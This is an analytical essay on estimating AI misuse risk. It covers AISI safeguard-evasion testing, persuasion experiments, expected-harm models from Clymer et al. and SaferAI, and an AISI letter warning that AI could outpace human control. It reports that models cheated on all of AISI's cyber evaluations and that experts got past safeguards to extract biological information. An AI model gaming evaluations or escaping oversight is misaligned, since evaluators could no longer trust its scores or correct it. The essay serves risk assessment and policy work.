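Safeguards are another reason test results can differ from real-world harm. AISI sometimes tests models with their safeguards switched off, but an ordinary user has to get past them. An AISI expert found a way to extract forbidden biological information from one model in 10 minutes, but doing so took more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. AISI found such a method for every system it tested, so safeguards may reduce the number of successful attackers, but not to zero. Safeguards also offer less protection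 once similar abilities reach models that anyone can download and alter. By mid-2026, AISI estimated that this took 4 to 7 months for cyber skills.

Cheating can also inflate a score, because a model that gets the answer by a shortcut has not necessarily shown the skill the task was meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

The same test result can be too low for one reason and too high for another. When a model attacks an undefended network with a small token budget, the budget may lower its score and the lack of defenders may raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. AISI has measured how much a bigger budget helps in cyber tests, but the April and May results don't include a matching figure for how much a defender would hinder the model. For now, readers know more about why the scores may be too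 low than about why they may be too high.

### Persuasive models and misinformed voters

AISI has studied both how well AI models can persuade people on political issues and what effects this might have. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The models tried to change participants' minds on political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Across all models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an additional shift of 1.59 points.

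In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that persuasiveness rises with scale in both open models and those from leading companies. The paper supports this only for the open models, which the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. For company-trained models, the estimated effect of scale was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it was not reliable. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in scale but trained differently in the final stages, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, so training methods seem to matter more than size.

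*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines how chatbots affect voters. The researchers surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research political issues. They then asked 1,147 other people to research topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. In both groups, research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones.

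The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02 on the statistical model's scale, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The effect of doing research at all was 0.26. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but the interval extends beyond that range in both directions, so the trial found no difference but did not rule out a small one. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* suggests that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", which is fair for the chatbots and the kind of use in the trial.

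Persuasive AI may still be harmful. The persuasion study measured opinions after a model had argued for one side, while the misinformation trial measured factual beliefs after people had looked something up. Luettgau and colleagues ran a further trial with 1,711 people, some of whom used a version of GPT-4o instructed to be persuasive, and found no added effect on beliefs. But the researchers had that version argue for a random side, which half the time was the user's own, and did not tell it to spread falsehoods. Someone running a disinformation campaign would choose the side and instruct the model to use falsehoods.

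Such a campaign would also need people's attention. Participants in the persuasion study were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* (December 2025) acknowledges that people may not choose to have these conversations outside an experiment. At the time, AISI saw little evidence of anyone using AI to persuade people maliciously on a large scale.

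Newer experiments also measure behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. AI also beat elite debaters at changing political opinions, but its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. The paper cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with the public, but its experiments do not measure how many people would reply to such messages.

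## Putting a number on the risk

The burglary sum has a more general form, which works for any harm that people cause on purpose:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × loss per success

"Expected" means the average over many such years, and any one year may be much better or worse. In an invented example, a hundred criminals each attempt a kind of online theft ten times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £50,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 thefts and £1 million in losses a year. If an AI system doubles the success rate, the expected harm is £2 million. If it also makes attacks so cheap that criminals try three times as often, the expected harm rises to £6 million. If defenders then use AI tools to halve the success rate, it falls to £3 million.

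Like the locksmith's test, a capability evaluation mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. In this example, the extra attempts add £4 million and the extra skill adds only £1 million, so someone who watched only the test scores would miss most of the increase. An evaluation that records cost and speed gives some indication of the number of attempts, but estimating the number of criminals and the size of the losses requires other data.

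### A calculation for an imaginary developer

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full method for calculating expected harm. Three of its six authors worked at AISI. The paper applies the method to an imaginary developer, so it gives no estimate for a real system.

The developer's model is capable enough to help with a large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that it lacks the ability. Instead, the developer must show that safeguards keep the expected harm, measured in deaths or money lost per year, below a chosen threshold. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means one of them spends more than two weeks on the project.

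The method treats safeguards as a cost in time. The developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each member needs. A second team works out how much time a banned user would lose in getting a new account, and the developer adds that on. The developer then combines this result with six other inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts' judgement |
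| Damage per success | Experts' judgement |
| How long people keep trying | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success after a given time, with no assistant | Experts' judgement |
| The same chance, with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| Harmful requests a novice makes in a given time | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

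If *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long people keep trying, then:

expected yearly harm = *aD* ∫ *p(t) f(t) dt*

The integral is the average chance of success across quick and patient attackers. Safeguards change *p(t)* by delaying it. If an attacker needs 30 days to reach a certain chance of success without safeguards, and evading them takes another 20, the attacker reaches that chance on day 50. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper prints the with-assistant curve in its formula for the no-assistant case, apparently by mistake.)

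Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are ten attempts a year and each success does £10 million of damage. Half the attackers give up after one month and half after six. With no assistant, the quick ones never succeed and the patient ones succeed 2% of the time. The average is 1%, so the expected harm is £1 million a year. With an unsafeguarded assistant, the chances rise to 2% and 10%, and the expected harm rises to £6 million. Safeguards use up the quick attackers' whole month, so none of them succeed, and delay the patient ones by two months, which cuts their chance to 6%. The expected harm is then £3 million, an uplift of £2 million over having no assistant.

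Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and state that some are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative, so that they err towards overstating the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. This leaves out people who make an attempt only because a new tool is available, and entering the higher number of attempts both with and without the assistant only partly corrects for them. If the assistant triples attempts from 10 to 30, the true uplift in the example is £9 million minus £1 million, or £8 million. Entering 30 in both cases gives only £6 million. The developer would have to enter 40 to get the right answer, and would need to know how much the assistant increases attempts to choose that number.

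Developers can also use the model to work out how quickly they must react. In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly fail completely, but the expected harm takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to exploit the failure. A developer who can fix or withdraw the system within a month would therefore act in time. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

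They call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. Using many conservative assumptions doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always overstates the danger will produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Only one of the seven inputs comes directly from a test, so most of the uncertainty comes from expert judgments about attackers.

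### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The fullest public attempt to put real figures into such a model comes from the non-profit SaferAI, not from AISI. In a pilot, its researchers translated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, into risk estimates. They used a procedure called the IDEA protocol, in which specialists make estimates, discuss them, and then estimate again. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended this into six steps:

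1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Build a model of each from the same four factors as in the formula above, with the attack divided into steps.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the yearly harm with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if a model reached a given score, with a best guess and a range.
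6. Combine the ranges into a distribution of yearly harm.

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They took the baselines from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Their indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark that tests models on weaknesses in real software. They arranged the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. For the last step they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, works out the harm, and repeats this many times to show how widely the results vary.

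In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm above the baseline. The models' estimates were significantly higher still for an AI system that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. Cyber scores have risen so much since then that this second case may now be more relevant. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated. If that is right, tests of skill measure only part of the growth in risk, as in the online theft example.

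Nine human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower. Their estimate of total risk was also lower and had less uncertainty. If the same pattern held in the other eight scenarios, those results are probably lower and appear more certain than human estimates would have been.

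The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable systems, which matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Are the numbers worth having?

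Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models. Murray and colleagues concede that the results are hard to validate because there are few data on harm that can be traced to AI. They point out that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement. But nuclear engineers can check many of their estimates against records of failed pumps and valves. Security specialists estimating how criminals would use a future AI system have no such records.

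The best reply is that people make these guesses anyway. An official who calls an AI model safe enough to release has assumed something about how many people will misuse it. If one expert writes down 100 attackers and another 10,000, they know what they disagree about and can check police records. Numerical predictions can also be tested against events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely move, its makers have to explain why. Cybercrime losses vary for many reasons and victims hide some losses, so this check would miss a small error, but it should catch one that large.

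Another weakness is that errors may not be independent. Suppose three factors in the £1 million example are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, at 90% confidence. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate ranges from about £150,000 to £6.7 million (treating each factor as log-normal, the usual choice for quantities that multiply). If all three errors go the same way, perhaps because every expert has underestimated how useful AI is to criminals, the range is £37,000 to £27 million. A Bayesian network can represent such links, but only those its makers know about and can estimate.

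Attackers and defenders also adapt. SaferAI's method fixes the relation between a benchmark score and the amount of harm, so that anyone can update the risk estimate when a new model is tested. But that relation will change as banks improve their defences or criminals find new targets. Clymer and colleagues deal with part of this problem by having the red team keep testing after release. The experts would also need to update their estimates regularly, which is slow and expensive.

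For rare disasters, there may be no baseline. Murray and colleagues note that, for biological weapons, the absence of past attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but this limit is loose. After thirty years without an event, the yearly chance could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence, and those years came before the AI system being assessed. Expected harm also fails to distinguish a rare disaster from frequent small losses. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing £1 billion has an expected harm of £1 million a year, the same as twenty thefts of £50,000 each year, though governments would not treat the two alike.

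A risk model without numbers avoids much of this trouble. Murray and colleagues favour numbers, but they think building the model has substantial value even before it has any, because it shows how separate abilities combine, where the bottlenecks are, and which further test would be most informative. If beginners always fail at one step and a new AI system gets them past it, the developer has good reason to protect that step whether the yearly loss is £1 million or £10 million. Clymer and colleagues likewise think experts can often judge a clear case directly, for example when getting past the safeguards takes more time than the AI's help would save.

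Words may also convey uncertainty more accurately than numbers. A figure of £3 million sounds firmer than "we don't know to within a factor of ten", and people tend to drop the range when they repeat the figure. A developer in a hurry could also slightly lower the assumed number of attempts and the assumed damage until the total fell below the threshold, and each change would look defensible. For loss of control, where the AI system itself is the actor, it isn't clear what to count as an attempt.

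Qualitative predictions can also be too vague to test. If an expert predicts that AI will "significantly" increase attacks, almost any outcome fits. Some researchers therefore look for methods between precise numerical estimates and qualitative judgement, and Murray and colleagues describe two. Wisakanto and others sort likelihood and severity into broad bands, each covering whole orders of magnitude. Rodriguez and others measure the resources an attack requires instead of the harm it causes. They count any step that takes at least 10% of those resources as a bottleneck, then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step.

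Estimating the risk in numbers seems worth the effort for common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, because the estimates can be compared with new cases every year. If a disaster has never happened, the evidence can probably support only a broad band, with the reasoning written out.

### What the institute told the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

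Neither passage contains a probability, and both contain the words "highly uncertain". In the first, the directors write that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They do not know how far this will go, or whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involved. In the second, their conclusion, they write with the same caveat that if nothing changes, AI could improve faster than people learn to supervise and control it, and that significant harm might follow.

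A reader could fairly take that sentence to mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and it gives no date or scale of harm. The directors could have told Burnham whether they meant something like one chance in a hundred or one in two, and by roughly when, while still being frank about their uncertainty. A single made-up percentage would not have been better, because the risk models for loss of control are so undeveloped.

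Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that part of the evidence is the ever faster growth of AISI's cyber time horizon. The AI minister had already cited this trend to Parliament in September, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The trend supports the first half of the directors' conclusion, that capabilities are advancing fast, at least in cybersecurity. It does not measure harm or how well people can control AI systems.

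There is less evidence on control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how likely the techniques are to fail.

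Burnham added that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. This figure is closer to real harm than any test score, and it bears on the number of attempts, which evaluations cannot measure. But it only counts reports, which may have risen partly because organisations have started looking for signs of AI, and it does not include the losses from the attacks.

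The message lost some of its uncertainty as people repeated it. After reading the first passage, Burnham said the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own. He also spoke of a "dangerous tipping point", which is more definite than either passage he read out.

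The government acted on the warning without waiting for a numerical estimate of the risk. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. A serious warning in words is enough to justify a committee. But if the standards are to include a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model, the governments will have to agree on that level, and AISI will need a way to tell whether a model has reached it.
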